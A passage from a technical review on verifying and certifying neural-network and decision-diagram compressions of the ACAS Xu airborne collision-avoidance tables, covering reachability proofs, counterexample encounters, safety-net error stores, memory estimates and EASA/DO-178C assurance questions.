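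*Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables* (2021) introduced closed-loop test cases for the same networks and analysed them with star sets. The journal version, *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, 2023), used ten cases, including a head-on encounter and chases from behind. Each case fixes the speeds and lets the own aircraft start anywhere in a 10,000-by-400-foot rectangle. Advisories come every two seconds instead of every second.

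Two tools, NNV and nnenum, proved all ten cases safe. To limit the computation, the researchers kept each set of positions paired with the advisory that produced it. In their example, which has two possible advisories at each step, this pairing reduced the number of sets after ten steps from 781,250 to 512.

NNV took an average of 39 hours per case, and nnenum took under three minutes. The paper describes the difference as about four orders of magnitude, but the reported times differ by a factor of about 800. nnenum is faster partly because it replaces the equations of motion with a local approximation derived from simulations. An applicant would need a proven limit on the approximation's error.

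The tools also differed on some advisories. In 1,000 simulations of an intruder chasing own aircraft from behind, the sideways positions they calculated for own aircraft differed by an average of 243 feet, with a maximum of more than 1,100 feet. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suggest that small numerical differences between the tools accumulated. Both versions of the encounter were safe, but an applicant would have to establish which one matched the aircraft.

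### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran started with every possible near mid-air collision and looked for encounters that could lead to one. They adapted Jia and Rinard's rounding method and applied it to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings.

The analysis began with steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which divided the collision states into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, the program reverses one second of motion and lists the rounded states the aircraft could have come from. It runs the network on each of these states and keeps those where the network gives the advisory that leads to the collision. It repeats this until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the networks' range.

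If the search gets that far back, the program replays the encounter with the original network and no rounding. A collision in the replay is therefore a real failure of the original network in the modelled encounter. If the replay is safe, the program makes the grid finer and searches again.

The model assumes that the sensors are perfect, that own aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately, and that the intruder flies straight at constant speed. These assumptions make collisions easier to avoid, so they limit the value of a safety proof, but they also make a failure harder to attribute to sensor error, a poor response to the advisory, or intruder manoeuvres.

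The search usually found an unsafe encounter within a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. Bak and Tran describe four in detail:

| Encounter | Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | What goes wrong | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow own aircraft | 140 | 1,113 | The turn begins as soon as the intruder is in range, but has too little effect | 309 ft |
| Chase from behind | 114 | 1,100 | Own aircraft turns into the intruder's path | 254 ft |
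| Fast own aircraft | 964 | 1,198 | A right turn continues for too long | 498.5 ft |
| Slower intruder | 111 | 390 | The advisory switches from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision | Under 500 ft |

The chase from behind is the most troubling, because the system causes the collision. These are some of the steps:

| Time (s) | Distance (ft) | Direction of intruder from own heading | Advisory |
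|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61,462 | 165.0° left | Clear of conflict |
| 7 | 54,540 | 165.5° left | Weak right |
| 8 | 53,551 | 167.1° left | Weak right |
| 54 | 7,604 | 120.2° right | Strong right |
| 61 | 254 | 76.8° right | Strong right |

Given the starting positions and speeds, the intruder would have passed about 4,300 feet away, on the right, if own aircraft had flown straight on. Instead, the network ordered 47 consecutive weak right turns and then several stronger ones.

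In the first three encounters, the intruder flies at more than 650 knots, while the standards cover speeds only up to 600. An applicant could exclude those cases from the operational design domain. The fourth is harder to exclude because the aircraft fly at about 66 and 231 knots.

Bak and Tran also proved some restricted cases safe. The rounded system had no unsafe encounters when own aircraft flew at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, and the proof took 32 minutes. But few uncrewed aircraft fly that fast, and the proof checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at such speeds could cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone between checks.

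At the two speeds Julian and Kochenderfer had used for HCAS, the method proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in 61 seconds, again with rounded states. On 128 virtual processors, that is at most about two processor-hours, compared with 227 processor-hours for the earlier proof.

Intruders that turn are harder to handle. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) simulated random encounters at the same altitude. In their broadest test, collisions were roughly 50 to 75 times as frequent when the intruder held a constant turn as when it flew straight. They thought the tools of the time could not achieve full verification, even for intruders that fly straight.

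### Is the network or the table at fault?

The title of Bak and Tran's paper attributes the collisions to the compression, but their experiments do not separate the network's errors from the table's. Separating them would require replaying the four encounters with the early prototype table used to train the networks. The network would be at fault in any encounter where the table avoided the collision, but where the table also led to one, even a perfect copy would have failed.

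In the encounter where own aircraft is slow, it turns as soon as the intruder comes within range. A table with the same range could not have alerted earlier, although it might have ordered a stronger turn. In the encounter with the slower intruder, the fatal switch occurs as the intruder crosses directly behind own aircraft. The intruder's direction then jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. A table would probably hold matching scores at both ends, so this failure looks more like a result of the compression.

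The current tables differ from that prototype, so replaying the encounters with them cannot settle the question, but it would show whether today's policy has the same weaknesses.

Irfan, Julian and colleagues (2020) directly compared neural networks with a lookup table for a different system, ACAS sXu. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, they trained 50 networks on an early version of the table and ran the same reachability analysis on the networks and the table. The own aircraft flew at 186 feet per second and the intruder at 142. The figures below are the horizontal separations that the analysis could guarantee, and safety requires at least 500 feet.

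| Where the encounter begins | Variation in turn rates (°/s) | Table (ft) | Networks (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far apart horizontally or vertically | 0 | 781 | 1,000 |
| Far apart horizontally or vertically | 0.1 | 410 | 819 |
| Far apart horizontally or vertically | 0.2 | 280 | 475 |
| Same altitude, far apart horizontally | 0 | 2,756 | 2,601 |
| Same altitude, far apart horizontally | 0.3 | 541 | 993 |
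| Same altitude, far apart horizontally | 0.5 | 460 | 820 |

The networks matched the table's advisory in only 94.4% of states, yet the analysis proved them safe in every case where it proved the table safe, and in some where it did not. This is good evidence that compression need not make a policy less safe. The result does not show that the table is dangerous, because the analysis overestimates where the aircraft can go and may do so by different amounts for the table and the networks. The analysis also covers only one pair of speeds, with own aircraft faster than the intruder, whereas the intruder is faster in all four of Bak and Tran's encounters.

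### An intruder at minimum distance

Collins Aerospace engineers used Marabou, a verifier that succeeded Reluplex, to examine a different kind of collision avoidance network, which Boeing had trained by trial and error in simulation, without a reference table. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, reports that the network always turned away from a close intruder flying in the same direction but failed to turn away from an incoming intruder at the minimum permitted distance of 2,000 metres.

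The engineers did not follow whole encounters. They asked whether the network could let the aircraft cross from just outside the minimum distance to just inside it. The distance d changes at the rate

$$\dot d=v_i\cos\alpha-v_o\cos\varphi$$

where v_i and v_o are the speeds of the intruder and own aircraft. The angles α and φ are those between each aircraft's heading and the line from own aircraft to the intruder. Suppose both fly at 60 metres per second, α is 58 degrees and φ is 60. The distance grows by 1.8 metres per second. If the network turns own aircraft three degrees towards the intruder, φ becomes 57 and the distance shrinks by 0.9 metres per second.

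The engineers considered only cases where some permitted turn would have kept the aircraft from getting closer. They still found failures for every intruder direction they sampled, and suggested that the training simulations had rarely reached this boundary. The check shows what the network does at the boundary, but not how often its earlier advisories would let the aircraft get that close. In Collins's flight demonstration, a separate monitor could replace the network's flight plan with one from a backup planner.

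### What an applicant can do with each result

If a counterexample also occurs with the aircraft's own code and arithmetic, it shows that the network violates a requirement. The applicant then has to retrain the network, exclude the conditions from the operational design domain or add a component that prevents the failure. Replaying the counterexample with the reference table shows whether the error is in the network, which the manufacturer can correct, or in the table, which concerns everyone who uses the standard. The encounter should also become a permanent test for later versions.

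A guarantee can support a requirement within the conditions it covers, but each assumption must be justified or monitored. Equipment can check that the speeds are within the proven range, but it cannot ensure that the intruder flies straight, as the proof assumes. To claim credit under DO-333, the applicant would also have to show that no collision can occur between the instants that the method checks.

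Of these results, only a statistical estimate gives a risk ratio, which an authority can compare directly with the table's own safety evidence. The estimate can also account for sensor noise, slow pilots and manoeuvring intruders, but it can miss rare failures. When Bak and Tran simulated random encounters with changing vertical separation, they found about one collision in 21 million encounters. At that rate, each batch of 1.5 million encounters they ran would have about a 93% chance of containing no collision.

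*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) combines the two approaches for networks based on VCAS. It calculates guarantees about the probability of a collision instead of estimating it from a sample. The guarantees depend on a model in which the intruder is equally likely to accelerate upwards, accelerate downwards or hold its vertical speed, so an applicant would have to show that real traffic is no more dangerous than the model.

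## Storing the entries the network gets wrong

An applicant with a complete list of a network's errors can correct them without retraining. The aircraft stores the table's advisory for every state the network gets wrong and checks this store, called a safety net, before using the network. The combined system then agrees with the reference table at every grid point, however many errors the network makes, though more errors require a larger store.

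The method works only if a reference gives the right answer for every state. In *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, a presentation on French research into certifying machine learning, Pagetti (2022) calls ACAS Xu the "simplest situation" because the network stands in for answers already known to be correct.

### How a safety net works

The developers build the safety net on the ground:

1. Train the networks and fix their weights.
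2. Run the networks on every state in the reference table.
3. Wherever the best advisory differs from the table's, store the state and the table's advisory.
4. Run the complete system on every state again, to confirm that no disagreement remains.

In flight, the equipment rounds the encounter to the nearest grid state and searches the store for it. If the state is there, the equipment issues the stored advisory. Otherwise it runs the network.

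The memory the system needs, in bytes, is

$$M = 4P + kE$$

where P is the number of network parameters at four bytes each, E is the number of errors, and k is the size of one stored entry. A larger network saves memory only if it removes enough errors to pay for its extra parameters, so the best size for the network depends on how compactly the developers store the errors.

### Checking boxes instead of points

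Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) introduced the method for the horizontal Xu logic in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. They wanted a guarantee that also covered encounters between grid points, so they divided the input space into boxes with grid points at the corners. Within each box, a network may give only advisories that the table gives at one or more of the corners. In 87% of the boxes, the table gives the same advisory at every corner, so the network must give that advisory throughout the box. Boxes where the researchers could not confirm that the network meets this requirement go into the store.

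DeepPoly, a fast abstract interpretation tool, ran first and confirmed 77–79% of the boxes in about 15 minutes. The slower solvers Reluplex and Planet then took 48 to 63 hours on the rest.

To keep the problem manageable, the researchers fixed τ at zero and the speeds at 438 feet per second for own aircraft and 414 for the intruder. This left three variables and 304,000 boxes. Including all the speeds in the table would give 36.8 million boxes, or 121 times as many. Checking them at the same rate as in the 48-hour run would take 242 days on one machine, and each box would be harder to check because it would have two more dimensions.

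Damour and colleagues fix the two speeds at about 260 and 245 knots. They say these speeds represent the worst case "most of the time", because slower aircraft lead to similar decisions. This justification does not cover the remaining cases or faster aircraft, and the standards go up to 600 knots.

| Network design | Parameters per network | Agreement with the table | Agreement below 20,000 ft | Agreement below 500 ft | Boxes in the store |
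|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public ACAS Xu design | 13,305 | 93.2% | 82.4% | 68.3% | 24,057 |
| Constant width, 50 units | 15,855 | 95.4% | 87.4% | 71.5% | 6,912 |
| Narrowing from 128 units | 28,229 | 95.8% | 89.2% | 75.6% | 1,664 |

Agreement is lowest at close range, where there is the least time to recover from an error. Below 5,000 feet, the table's costs jump from about 0 to 15,000, a change that a small network represents poorly. At very short range, the costs of different advisories are also nearly equal.

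The narrowing design matched the table only 0.4 percentage points more often than the constant-width design, but it needed about a quarter as many stored boxes. Overall agreement therefore poorly predicts the size of the store, at least for this one combination of τ and speeds.

### How much memory the first design needs

Damour and colleagues report that their 45 networks take between 102.6 and 217.8 MB, but these figures are about 45 times too large. All 45 networks in the public design have 598,725 parameters in total, which take 2.28 MiB at four bytes each. Multiplying 2.28 by 45 gives exactly 102.6, and the same mistake accounts for the other two published sizes.

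| Network design | Parameters in all 45 networks | Published size | Size at four bytes per parameter | Boundaries of the stored boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public ACAS Xu design | 598,725 | 102.6 MB | 2.28 MiB | 564 kB |
| Constant width, 50 units | 713,475 | 122.4 MB | 2.72 MiB | 162 kB |
| Narrowing from 128 units | 1,270,305 | 217.8 MB | 4.85 MiB | 39 kB |

Pagetti (2023), a co-author of the 2021 study, gives 3 MB for the 45 networks, which fits the corrected figures. Christensen and colleagues repeat the uncorrected 122 and 218 MB and attribute them to large networks, but the constant-width networks are smaller than the ones they trained themselves.

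The last column also needs correcting because its 24 bytes per box cover only the coordinates of two opposite corners, not the table entries that the equipment needs once it has found the box. Storing five two-byte scores for each of the eight corners would add at most 80 bytes per box. The total for the constant-width design would still be only about 3.4 MiB.

That total covers networks for every τ and previous advisory, but a store for only one τ and one pair of speeds. If the same share of boxes failed at all speeds, the constant-width design would need about 836,000 five-dimensional boxes at τ = 0. The boundaries of each box would take 40 bytes, or 33 MB in all. Boniol and colleagues give 65 MB for a network and its safety net with one table parameter fixed. Their figure comes from Arthur Clavière's 2023 doctoral thesis and describes a different case, so it does not contradict the smaller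 total here.

### The assurance case

An assurance case sets out the claims an applicant makes about a system, the evidence for each claim and the reasoning that connects them. Damour and colleagues built one with 120 elements for the Xu safety net and published three parts of it. They followed ARP4754A, the industry guidance on developing aircraft systems.

| Claim | Supporting evidence | Main gap |
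|---|---|---|
| The developers have captured the requirements | The networks must decide as the table does, the store must hold the table's decisions, and a check must switch to the store wherever a network fails | The requirements concern advisories, but the full logic also uses scores |
| The developers have found and mitigated every situation where the network is not robust | The property is correctly defined, the boxes cover the input space, verifiers have checked each box, and the store covers the failures | The published check covers one τ and one pair of speeds |
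| The requirements are right for the system | The training data are complete, and simulations compare the new system with the table | The simulations must include noisy sensors and several intruders |

The last claim has a defeater (the notation's term for a reason the argument might fail), which is that a correct copy of the table may not be enough to validate the requirements. The researchers therefore added simulations of whole encounters. The case also relies on the table being an accepted standard, but it cites DO-385 and ED-256, which cover ACAS Xa. For ACAS Xu, an applicant would have to cite DO-386 and ED-275.

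Five of the same researchers then adapted the argument to the industry standard that SAE and EUROCAE were drafting. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, present reusable patterns of argument and apply them to ACAS Xu. As Christensen and colleagues summarise it, the central argument has three claims:

1. The table is the formal specification.
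2. Exact agreement with the table is therefore exhaustive verification against the requirements.
3. The developers know every remaining disagreement, and the store corrects it.

The claim about the specification is only partly true. A system could return the right advisory for every state and still decide differently from the lookup table when the standard logic combines scores to handle noisy sensors or several intruders.

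Applying the box test to every box does not establish that the network agrees exactly with the table, even at grid points. If a box has strong left at one corner and strong right at another, a network that gives strong right at both can pass. Damour and colleagues' statement that their outputs will be "exactly the same" as the table's is therefore too strong for the roughly 13% of boxes with mixed advisories.

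For the store to correct every disagreement, the aircraft must also run the same networks, with the same arithmetic, that the developers used to build the store. Gabreau and colleagues describe their argument as a free interpretation of an unfinished draft, and expect that parts of it may have to change.

### The German Aerospace Center's version

The German Aerospace Center applied the method in 2024 to HCAS and VCAS, the simplified public systems. Its study defined a machine-readable file listing every network and store, and checks that they cover the input space without gaps or overlaps, but did not disclose enough detail for others to reproduce the results. The August 2026 study by Christensen and colleagues disclosed enough detail to reproduce its results and published the networks, stores and code.

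They compared three activation functions, the rules that determine each hidden unit's output, and varied the number of hidden layers from two to seven and the units per layer from 25 to 200. For each combination, they trained networks to reproduce either all the scores or only the best advisory, and repeated the training five times.

Three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units worked best. Larger networks gave less consistent results without reliably reducing the errors. ReLU did better than two newer alternatives, LeakyReLU and GELU. Christensen and colleagues think this is because its sharp bends suit a table whose advisories change abruptly.

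Networks trained only on the best advisory needed stores at least ten times smaller than networks trained on the scores, particularly when the networks were small. However, the score-trained networks used plain squared error. Christensen and colleagues say this matches earlier research, but Julian and Kochenderfer had used the asymmetric loss, which preserves the advisory much better. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the benefit of training without the scores. Damour and colleagues had found the opposite overall. Their score-trained network reached 96.3% agreement and their advisory-trained network 76.1%, although the advisory-trained network did better below 500 feet.

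These are the final systems:

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40, with 3 hidden layers of 100 units | 9, with 5 hidden layers of 100 units |
| States in all subsystems | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Average agreement before correction | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored entries, calculated from the agreement | About 7,500 | About 813,500 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
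| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The VCAS networks seem to do worse than the HCAS networks, but in the architecture study the median share of errors was ten to a hundred times lower for VCAS than for HCAS. A few poor VCAS networks could explain the reversal. If one of the nine VCAS networks were wrong in a fifth of its states and the others were perfect, average agreement would be 97.8%.

HCAS has its own difficulty because its two angles jump from 180 to −180 degrees. Christensen and colleagues suggest giving the network the sine and cosine of each angle instead. This would remove the jump and might also help with the failure Bak and Tran found directly behind own aircraft.

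### What a compact store would save

Nearly all the memory in the VCAS system goes to the store, which uses about 285 bytes per entry. The entries sit in a search structure called a k-d tree, which finds nearby points quickly but has a large overhead. Christensen and colleagues propose storing each entry as four coordinates of four bytes each and one byte for the advisory. They estimate that this would reduce the VCAS total to 20 MiB. The published figures give a lower result:

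$$9\times 4{,}053{,}465\times 0.0223\approx 813{,}500 \text{ entries}$$

$$813{,}500\times 17 \text{ bytes}\approx 13.2 \text{ MiB},\qquad 13.2+1.44\approx 14.6 \text{ MiB}$$

A total of 20 MiB would be about 24 bytes per entry, so the published estimate may include overhead or a safety margin.

Numbering the grid states would save more space. Each VCAS subsystem has about 4.05 million states, so a state number takes 22 bits, and identifying one of nine advisories takes four bits. Each entry would then fit in four bytes, reducing the total to about 4.5 MiB.

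The encoding also changes the best network size. Doubling the parameters of one VCAS network adds 167 kB. At 285 bytes per entry, the larger network saves memory overall if it removes more than about 590 errors, or 0.65% of the average network's total. At four bytes per entry, it has to remove nearly 42,000, or 46%. A developer who chose the network before compressing the store would probably end up with a larger network than necessary.

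Christensen and colleagues report storage reductions of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS, but they compare both systems with the 4 GiB needed for the real ACAS tables. The HCAS scores take only about 41 MiB at four bytes each, and the VCAS scores about 1.2 GiB. Relative to these sizes, the safety nets reduce storage by factors of about 8.6 for HCAS and 5.6 for VCAS.

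Even that comparison favours the safety nets, because their networks no longer return usable scores. A plain list that stores each state's best advisory in one byte would take 2.05 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS, less than the published safety nets. With the compact encodings, the VCAS safety net is smaller than the plain list, but the HCAS safety net is still larger because its networks alone take 3.22 MiB.

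### What happens between grid points

Christensen and colleagues check individual grid points and leave continuous regions, which they say the box method covers, to future work. However, their rounding step already provides the guarantee that Damour and colleagues sought. Rounding each variable to its nearest grid value always gives a corner of the surrounding box, and the system then returns the table's advisory for that corner.

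| | Checking points, with rounding | Checking boxes, without rounding |
|---|---|---|
| At a grid point | The table's advisory for that point | The table's advisory for that point or another corner of the surrounding boxes |
| Between grid points | The table's advisory for the nearest corner | The table's advisory for one of the corners |
| Tool needed | A program that runs the network | A formal verifier |
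| Main disadvantage | The advisory can change only where the rounding changes | The check is slow, and the property allows some disagreement with the table |

Point checking with rounding therefore gives the stronger guarantee with the simpler tool, but rounding can move an encounter a long way. The HCAS grid has steps of 8,000 feet at its greatest distances and 9 degrees for both angles, so an intruder 40,000 feet away could be more than 3,000 feet to the side of its rounded position.

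Neither guarantee makes the system equivalent to one that interpolates between table entries. In an invented example, an intruder is approaching, and the table has these scores at two neighbouring distances:

| Distance | Clear of conflict | Weak left |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 ft | −2 | −3 |
| 7,000 ft | −12 | −4 |

With interpolation, weak left becomes the best advisory at about 8,780 feet, while a system that rounds issues no advisory until 8,000 feet. At the HCAS head-on closing speed of 400 feet per second, rounding delays the turn by about two seconds, even though both systems agree with the table at both grid points.

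Christensen and colleagues call their rounding a deliberate deviation from the original system, which interpolates, whereas Boniol and colleagues say that Xu looks up the nearest grid point. If the approved logic interpolates, an applicant would have to simulate the rounded system rather than just reuse the evidence for the table.

Networks trained only on the best advisory return no scores to average when sensor noise produces several candidate states. The networks in the 2021 study do return scores, but the box test checks only which advisory is best. Extending the safety net to the scores would take a lot of storage, because a network rarely reproduces a score exactly. The applicant would have to define an acceptable error and store every state where the network's error exceeded it.

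### Whether full agreement satisfies EASA

Christensen and colleagues write in their abstract that EASA's guidelines require outputs to be 100% correct on the grid, but in their introduction they write that the safety net's protection exceeds EASA's requirements. The introduction is more accurate. Issue 02 of the concept paper does not specify how closely the network must match the table and leaves the requirements to the applicant. EASA has come closest to a 100% requirement in the MLEAP project's target of fitting the tables completely, but that target has no regulatory force. The 100% requirement is therefore the applicant's own choice. It is a sensible one because the applicant then doesn't have to justify each difference from the table.

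A safety net provides strong evidence for the three objectives that Christensen and colleagues emphasise, with some conditions:

- For LM-04, the generalisation bound is zero if the equipment rounds every input, because the corrected system then has no errors against the table, whatever the mix of encounters in service. The bound says nothing about the harm that rounding itself may do.
- For LM-10, the verification of the trained network, the full comparison is enough if the requirement is to match the table at every grid point. If the requirements also cover scores, sensor noise or several intruders, the applicant needs further tests.
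- For IMP-11, which repeats that verification inside the complete constituent, a comparison on a workstation is not enough. The aircraft's arithmetic could produce an error that is missing from the store, so the applicant has to repeat the comparison on the aircraft's computer.

Christensen and colleagues also claim that the comparison meets the stability and robustness objectives. This claim is too strong for stability because the table's own advisories change abruptly, and for robustness because conventional code still has to detect inputs outside the domain.

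The argument would be less complete under the proposed Issue 03, which splits LM-04 into two requirements, one for a bound estimated before testing and one for a bound confirmed afterwards. Christensen and colleagues expect a safety net to meet the second requirement, but acknowledge that the first remains a problem for large networks.

### Why the network still needs the higher software level

The store covers only errors that the developers found on the ground, although the name "safety net" suggests that it catches every network failure. In any other state, the equipment issues the network's advisory without checking it. If a coding error or a corrupted weight changes that advisory in flight, the store cannot detect the change.

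In the VCAS system, the network chooses the advisory in almost 98% of states, including states that call for a climb or descent, so its failure could have the same hazardous effect as a failure of the whole system. This undermines the case for developing the store to Level B and the network to Level C. An independent monitor could support a lower level for the network by checking every advisory in flight, but it would need its own way of determining which advisories are safe.

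Conventional techniques can protect the stored numbers. For example, the equipment can verify a checksum when it loads the weights and the store, and repeat the check during flight. The applicant must also ensure that the store matches the networks. If a maintenance update installed new networks with an old store, the store would contain corrections for the old networks' errors and miss any errors that only the new networks make.

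### Scaling up to the real system

Christensen and colleagues warn that a production system would be much larger. They estimate that the full Xu range would have 1.2 billion states for each combination of τ and previous advisory. For Xa, the number of states per previous advisory would rise from about 4 million to 130 million.

The table below gives the estimated size of the store alone. The error rate for the current Xu tables comes from the constant-width networks of Damour and colleagues. The estimate for the full Xu range applies the HCAS error rate to 40 subsystems, which is optimistic because the networks would also have to handle different speeds.

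| Domain | States | Errors | Stored entries | With full coordinates | With numbered states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 36.5 million | 2.23% | 0.81 million | 14 MB | 3.3 MB |
| Current Xu tables | 449 million | 4.58% | 20.6 million | 514 MB | 82 MB |
| Full Xu range at HCAS resolution | 48 billion | 0.35% | 168 million | 3.5 GB | 840 MB |

For the current Xu tables, the encoding determines whether the method is practical. The store would fill the memory of a 512 MB flight management computer if it used full coordinates, but numbered states would bring it within the 120 MB target that Julian and colleagues set for older equipment. The full range would not fit on the 512 MB computer with either encoding.

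Memory is likely to become a problem before verification time does, because a modern computer could evaluate small networks on even 48 billion states in about a week.

### Errors copied from the table

A safety net restores the table's advisory wherever the network differs from it, including where the table is wrong. It therefore reproduces any dangerous advisories like those Jeannin and colleagues found in run 13, along with the property violations Boniol and colleagues found in the Xu tables.

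Correcting every difference may also remove improvements. Irfan and colleagues could prove their sXu networks safe in some cases where they could not prove the table safe. A safety net would restore the table's behaviour at every grid point.

The store could instead hold a corrected advisory for a state where specialists agree the table is wrong. This would need no retraining and would leave every other grid state unchanged. But the system would deliberately depart from the standard, so the applicant would have to justify the new advisory in the safety assessment and check its effect on whole encounters. Two aircraft might also coordinate badly if only one carried the correction. It is therefore better to correct a flaw in the table in the standard itself, after which every manufacturer can rebuild its store from the new edition.

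## Exact compression without a network, and the cost of each option on avionics hardware

A safety net restores advisories that the network lost. A lossless encoding of the table would leave nothing to restore, so a reviewer might ask why the applicant needs a network at all. In 2026, Boniol and colleagues encoded every advisory from the five Xu tables, without loss, in decision diagrams that take up about 12 MB. But the diagrams do not keep the scores, so a network could still be useful where the logic needs them.

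### Earlier ways to shrink the table

The simplest method is to store fewer or shorter numbers. Engineers had already removed grid points from the Xu table, which made it somewhat less accurate. Researchers working on an early version of ACAS Xa found that they could store each score in two bytes instead of four with no appreciable loss of performance. Many states have identical sets of scores, so block compression, which was developed for the same tables, stores each distinct set only once.

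Decision trees repeatedly split the states using questions such as "is the intruder closer than 10,000 feet?" and store one answer at the end of each branch. They were too inaccurate for the Xu table even at 100 MB.

Origami compression, the symmetry-based method, looks for larger repeated pieces. Julian and colleagues divided the table into 25 smaller ones, one for each pair of previous and current advisories. They subtracted from each table its lowest scores across all values of τ and kept those scores in a separate offset table. Many of the remainders were nearly alike, some after swapping left and right. The program stores one copy for each group of similar remainders, and a tolerance sets how similar they must be.

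| Remainders stored | Size | States where the best advisory changed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 812.6 MB | 0.34% |
| 8 | 492.6 MB | 0.36% |
| 7 | 446.9 MB | 5.98% |
| 1 | 172.7 MB | 11.61% |

Each remainder takes about 45.7 MB, which leaves 127 MB for the offset tables, already more than the 120 MB target for older equipment. The sizes are also consistent with storing each score in two bytes, so part of the saving comes from shorter numbers. The version with eight remainders is only about 2.3 times smaller than a two-byte version of the whole table.

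Origami compression keeps the scores, and reading them takes only about 30% longer than reading the original table. But the current Xu tables have 3.7 times as many scores. If they contain the same amount of repetition, the version with eight remainders would grow to about 1.8 GB, too much for a flight management computer with 512 MB.

### How a decision diagram works

A binary decision diagram is a decision tree that stores identical branches only once and leaves out questions that cannot affect the answer. The three-variable example in Boniol and colleagues has the same logic as the alert rule used earlier to explain test coverage: alert if the intruder is close and either converging or at the same height.

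A full tree for this rule asks seven questions on its way to eight outcomes. A diagram needs fewer, and the number depends on their order:

| Order of questions | Diagram | Questions stored |
|---|---|---|
| Converging, close, same height | If converging, ask whether close. If not converging, ask whether close and then whether at the same height. | 4 |
| Close, converging, same height | If not close, no alert. If close, ask whether converging, and only if not, whether at the same height. | 3 |

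Asking about distance first removes a question because no alert is possible when the intruder is far away.

To apply this to ACAS Xu, Boniol and colleagues numbered the grid values of each variable and wrote the numbers in Gray code, a form of binary in which neighbouring numbers differ by a single bit. Going from 3 to 4 changes three bits in ordinary binary (011 to 100) but only one in Gray code (010 to 110). Each state takes 30 bits, and each question in the diagram is about one of them. Neighbouring encounters usually have the same advisory, so Gray code makes it easier for the program to find branches it can merge.

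The program then searched for a better order of questions. For the table used after a strong right advisory, reordering cut the diagram from 902,180 questions to 483,638. Boniol and colleagues built a diagram for each advisory, discarded the largest, and combined the other four. A state that matches none of those four must have the fifth advisory.

The five compiled diagrams take between 1.8 and 2.8 MB each, compared with 944 MB for each table. Boniol and colleagues ran the generated C code on every state in the tables, and it always gave the same advisory as the table. The nine networks that would replace one table take about 0.5 MB, but they do not reproduce it exactly.

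Much of the saving comes from dropping the scores. Each of the five possible advisories fits in three bits, so a plain list of the best advisory for each of the 449 million states would take 168 MB. That is 14 times the size of the diagrams, but it would fit in a computer with 512 MB of memory and needs no network or diagrams. The diagrams matter most for equipment with less memory.

### What the diagrams cannot do

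Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams handle only one intruder, because with several the logic combines scores, which the diagrams do not store. Storing them would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams substantially larger. They suggest saving space by handling the large "clear of conflict" regions separately, but have not built that version.

The limitation also affects encounters with a single intruder, because the logic needs scores to account for sensor noise and apply the online adjustments. A diagram can return only an advisory for each candidate state, and a vote among those advisories could miss a turn that has the best weighted score.

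Networks that return scores avoid this problem in principle, but they often misorder the lower-ranked advisories. Christensen and colleagues' safety nets use networks trained only on the best advisory, so they share the diagrams' limitation. For a system that needs only the best advisory at the nearest grid point, the diagrams seem better because they are exact without a separate store of corrections.

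### What 1.5 million lines of code mean for DO-178C

The generated program has about 1.5 million lines of C that describe the diagrams, plus a few hundred that evaluate them. A reviewer checking 100 lines an hour would need 15,000 hours, or more than eight working years, to read the whole program. The applicant's workload depends on whether the lines that describe the diagrams count as code or as data.

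If each question is a branch in the program, the coverage required at Level B would be more useful for the diagram than for a network, because the diagram's branches determine its output. Running all 449 million states would reach nearly all the branches, with the possible exception of those for invalid inputs. Thirty bits allow about 1.07 billion combinations, and only 8.4% of them are grid states. From the published description, an invalid combination would match none of the four stored advisories, so the diagram would return the fifth. In the diagram used after a strong right advisory, the fifth is weak left. Conventional code would have to reject invalid inputs before they reached the diagram.

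An applicant could instead store the questions as a list of numbers and treat that list as a parameter data item. Only the few hundred lines of code that read the list would then have to meet all the requirements for code. Unlike a network's weights, each element of the list would have a defined correct value, because only one reduced diagram exists for a given table and order of questions. A second team could build the diagrams with different software and compare the results element by element.

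The diagrams also avoid the Level C limit in EASA's guidance and the draft industry standard, because creating them involves no learning process. Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper extends to symbolic AI, but an exact encoding of an existing table is unlikely to qualify as symbolic AI. An applicant could therefore seek Level B approval under the existing software rules.

### Comparing the options

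The times below are in microseconds, measured on desktop computers or workstations. The maximum times are the longest measured, not proven limits.

| | Full tables | Networks alone | Networks with a safety net | Decision diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 4.7 GB | 2.4 MB | 4.8 MiB (HCAS), 223 MiB (VCAS) | 11.9 MB |
| Exact at grid points | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Average time | 123 | 1.6 | 20 (HCAS), 46 (VCAS) | 0.45 |
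| Longest measured time | 7,964 | 3,010 | Not reported | 2,640 |
| Several intruders | Yes | Yes, but with errors in the scores | Not with the published networks | No |
| Main verification task | Check the data file and a short lookup program | Justify every kind of error, under machine learning rules | Check the networks and the store together, under machine learning rules | Check a very large generated file, under ordinary software rules |

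Christensen and colleagues obtained the safety-net figures using the simplified public systems and a different computer, so the figures do not show how a safety net for the full Xu tables would perform. Their networks ran faster on the processor than on a graphics card, because moving the data took longer than the small calculation.

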